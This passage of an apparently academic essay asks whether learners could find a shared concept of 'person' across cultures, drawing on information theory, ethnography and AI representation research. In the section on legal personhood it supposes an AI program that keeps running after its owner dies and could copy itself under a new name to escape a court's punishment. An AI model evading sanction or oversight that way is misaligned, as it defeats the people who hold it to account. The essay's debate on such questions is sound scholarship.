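An invented example shows how much disagreement the theorem allows. Suppose Alice gives each of 100 beings two yes-or-no labels, one for conduct (whether it acts as a person would) and one for treatment (whether its neighbours treat it as a person). The labels agree for 90 beings, with 45 yes on both and 45 no on both. Of the other 10, five act like persons but are not treated as persons, and five are treated as persons but do not act like them.

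Before Alice looks at anything, she has 1 bit of uncertainty about a being's conduct, because half the beings get a yes. If she then learns that its neighbours treat it as a person, the chance that it acts like one is 45 in 50, or 90%. The remaining uncertainty is:

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Even though the two answers agree nine times out of ten, almost half of the original uncertainty remains. If they agreed 99 times out of 100, about 0.08 bits would remain.

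| Answers that agree | Chance of a wrong guess | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 90 in 100 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 99 in 100 | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| All | 0% | None |

Alice could define "person" by conduct. Mediation then holds exactly, but redundancy fails by 0.47 bits because she can't reliably infer conduct from treatment. Whatever latent variable Bob uses, knowing it would leave her at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty about conduct, since it must predict conduct at least as well as treatment does. If she instead chose a latent variable with 0.47 bits missing given either observation alone, Wentworth and Lorell's general bound would add the two errors, so it would guarantee the translation of only 0.06 of her 1 bit.

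They set no limit on how much error is too much, but their worked example gives a sense of scale. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The second result leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, mainly because some coins are nearly fair. Agreement in 99 cases out of 100 leaves nearly as little uncertainty, but agreement in 90 leaves much more.

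An average also doesn't show which cases the errors come from. Suppose 98 of the beings are easy cases, such as free adults and cooking pots, in which conduct and treatment always agree. The other two are hard cases, such as slaves, newborns, ancestors or patients on ventilators, in which they agree half the time, no better than chance. Conduct and treatment then agree 99 times in 100 overall, so a learner could report an error of 0.08 bits and still be useless for the questions people argue about.

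It is also doubtful that standing mediates between treatment and conduct, because the two affect each other directly. A slave whose master whips him for answering back learns to keep quiet, and a baby whose parents talk to it learns to talk. Two slaves may have the same standing, yet the one whose master whips more readily may say less, so knowing their standing does not remove the link between how others treat them and how they act.

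Alice could do better by recording how two households in the same village treat a baby, rather than what the baby does. After the naming, both households greet it by name, and she could learn its standing from either one. Once she knew its standing, she would learn little about one household's greeting from the other's. Standing within one village might therefore be a natural latent, or close to one. That would support Leibo and colleagues, but Alice would have one latent variable for each village and no reason to think they were the same.

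### When witnesses disagree about what happened

Wentworth and Lorell's first requirement, agreement on observables, is a problem wherever people dispute what was observed. Suppose a Tallensi child falls ill soon after its father neglects an offering. The father thinks his own dead father sent the illness, while a visiting doctor thinks it is malaria. If the observation is "what the dead man did", the father expects the dead man to act and the doctor gives any such action a probability of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

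Alice can avoid the dispute by recording only what both men would accept, such as that the child fell ill and the father killed a goat at the shrine. Wentworth and Lorell allow this, because they require Alice and Bob to agree only about the observations in question. The doctor and the father could then predict equally well who will receive offerings this year and next. Whether a dead man has sons and a shrine could be close to a natural latent for these observations. The doctor would know who counts as an ancestor, which is roughly what Fortes's definition provides.

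But the father would think the doctor had missed the point, because to him an ancestor is someone who acts, and the neutral record contains no action by the dead. A record that both men accept has to leave out what they disagree about, so a translation of "ancestor" that succeeds in this sense doesn't show that they mean the same thing by it.

The stone that Alec Keeper said he saw rolling after his father is a harder case, because it is disputed whether the stone moved, whereas both men saw that the child was ill. Viveiros de Castro's jaguar is harder still, because nobody can ask it whether it sees blood or beer.

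Wentworth and Lorell assume that each learner has one model with one set of probabilities. But if a single Vezo adult moves between two views of the dead during one funeral, Alice would first have to decide which view to translate.

### Agreement among similar learners

Some researchers expect different learners to converge on the same concepts. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that, in a few studies, more powerful AI models seemed to represent things more similarly to one another than weaker models did. The Platonic representation hypothesis goes further, holding that such systems converge because they are all learning about one reality. If so, agreement among them about persons might be a sign that persons are a natural kind of thing.

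*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, offers a more cautious explanation: learners that face similar pressures and similar data may arrive at similar concepts, and learners of another kind might not. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. Agreement among similar learners would therefore show that they are alike, but it wouldn't show that the concept is a feature of the world.

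The essay's main evidence comes from image recognition. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but after tiny changes that a person barely notices, designed to mislead the classifier, it may confidently label an apple a toaster. Classifiers that process each picture at several resolutions are much harder to mislead, and the changes that do work make sense to people, such as adding spikes and green skin to turn an elephant into a dinosaur. Whether a classifier learned human-like concepts therefore depended partly on how the researchers built it. A learner could similarly agree with people that every ordinary neighbour is a person, yet go badly wrong about an unusual one.

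The training task matters as well. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained models on tasks involving cities and found that models trained on several tasks developed similar internal maps, even when they had no tasks in common. But training on certain tasks made the models much worse at fitting in new cities added later. If a similar effect applied to persons, a system trained on lawsuits might place a river newly recognised as a person quite differently from one trained on funerals.

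Some of the needs that give rise to a concept of the person are probably common to all human communities. People have to know whom to trust with a loan, whom to blame for a theft and who will look after a child. Grace Harris appeals to such needs in arguing that the idea of the self is universal. The idea might be of no use to a creature that never borrowed, raised young or died.

Language models provide poor evidence on whether a learner could find a shared referent for "person" because they learn from what people have written. *An Ontology of Representations* argues more generally that AI systems converge on a human-scale world that has already passed through human instruments and theories. If a model trained on English books agrees with English speakers about what counts as a person, the agreement reflects its training data. A learner never exposed to human language would provide much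 better evidence.

Still, a concept that depends on social life can have a good referent. Money would not exist without people, yet an alien who studied markets could work out what it is. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that aliens who studied Earth would come to understand money and promises, among other things. The argument therefore counts against the claim that any intelligent being would think of persons, but not against the claim that a careful student of human communities could find out what those communities mean by "person".

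A published reply to the essay defends the stronger view for many concepts, on the grounds that every learner needs to predict well and use its resources efficiently. But it tentatively excludes "good" as humans understand it. "Person" here means a being with claims and duties, so the concept is more like "good" than like temperature.

### Obligations to rivers, ships and AI systems

Leibo and colleagues define personhood as a bundle of obligations, owed both by and to a being, that a community finds useful to assign. They reject the search for something that makes a being a person. The being also needs an "address", such as a body, a name or an entry in a register, so that others can find it and hold it to account.

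They argue that communities can separate the rights and responsibilities bundled together in personhood. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, though nobody owes the ship kindness. The law allows this because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. With the Whanganui River, the tribes' main concern is what people owe the river.

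Leibo and colleagues expect AI systems to need similarly varied arrangements. Imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is nobody to sue. A court that could treat it as a legal person might seize its funds or stop it from operating. They suggest something like the *peculium*, a fund that Roman masters let slaves trade with, which limited the master's liability. They also describe an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, which advises her family for decades. Her great-grandchildren might feel that deleting it would wrong the family, whether or not it could feel pain.

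Legal personhood would work less well for an AI program than for a ship, because a program that a court had punished could copy itself and return under a new name. Registration would have to tie each copy to its history. Leibo and colleagues also warn that companies can design AI companions to exploit people's tendency to see whatever talks to them as a friend. And if proof of being human became valuable, poor people might sell their identity documents to AI systems.

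The weakness of Leibo and colleagues' account is clearest in cases of exclusion. If a community decides who is a person, then enslaved people whom a whole society refused to recognise were not persons, and it is hard to say what the society had got wrong. Leibo and colleagues would reply that people can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another, or by pointing to the harm it does, and abolitionists often did argue this way. But many abolitionists also thought that enslaved people had been persons all along, and on their account this claim becomes a proposal for new norms.

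Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that a being need not have feelings to be a person, but for them its standing comes from what it can do. They don't think that current AI systems have the two capacities they require, or that future systems will acquire them by accident. Developers might soon be able to build such systems deliberately, though. They consider four responses:

- adding a requirement that persons have feelings
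- giving up Rawls's account
- treating these systems as persons on the same terms as humans
- accepting them as persons while working out afresh what they and humans owe each other

They tentatively prefer the last, because such beings might differ greatly from humans in what it takes for them to survive, what makes one of them the same individual over time, and why they cooperate.

Suppose somebody built a system with both capacities and no community recognised it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say it already had valid claims and people were wronging it. Leibo and colleagues would say there was no such fact, only a case for changing the norms. They would still disagree if they gave up the word "person", so the dispute isn't just verbal. It closely resembles the one between Gyekye and Menkiti over whether the community makes someone a person.

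### Learning usage without finding a referent

A system could learn to predict how each community treats a given being without finding anything the communities have in common. It might learn that the Tallensi won't make a full ancestor of a man without sons, that the Suku ask any dead elder for luck, and that a Japanese patient's legal status may depend on whether he is an organ donor. In the same way, a traveller can learn which side of the road each country drives on without finding one that is correct everywhere.

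Even if all communities used a single rule for who counts as a person, they would not necessarily apply it to the same beings. In Viveiros de Castro's account, what *masa* refers to depends on who is speaking, and the rule might work the same way.

Researchers could test whether communities share something by training a system on records from thirty of them and then giving it a few examples from another. If it predicted the rest of that community's records better than a system trained only on those examples, the communities would have something in common. To tell whether this was a concept of the person or only general knowledge of customs, they could check whether records of whom people blame and bury helped more than records of how they farm. They would also need communities with little shared history, since neighbours borrow each other's customs.

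The records would have to describe what people do. If they consisted of ethnographers' summaries, the system might find a shared concept only because many ethnographers had written "person" in English.

Descriptions of behaviour can mislead as well. In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) criticises AI researchers for assuming that they can infer people's values from behaviour. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink, which may look exactly like a twitch. Similarly, a baby's grave outside the cemetery can be a sign of exclusion or, as among the Mapuche, of care.

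Schmer-Galunder also argues that the people who compile AI datasets treat a person as a separate individual with fixed attributes, and a community as a collection of such individuals. She sees a sign of this in the researcher Kate Crawford's study of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that helped to launch the modern AI boom. Crawford found 2,833 subcategories of "person", and one picture of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic". Schmer-Galunder writes that relational ideas of the person are "nowhere to be found in AI datasets".

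That claim is too strong if it includes the text that language models learn from, since anthropologists have written a great deal about dividuals and training data with enough books will include some of it. Her statement that most societies have held relational ideas also repeats the contrast between the West and everyone else that Spiro and LiPuma questioned. Her criticism is much more convincing for data that record each individual separately, such as labeled photographs.

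The invented example of 100 beings involves the same choice, since somebody had to decide what counted as one being before recording its conduct. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the world into observations, but that division may be what the communities disagree about. Suppose a Bardi man answers a blow by hitting his attacker's brother. A record with one row for each man would show him hitting somebody who did nothing to him, while a record with one row for each family would show a blow repaid, leaving the learner one fewer exception to explain.
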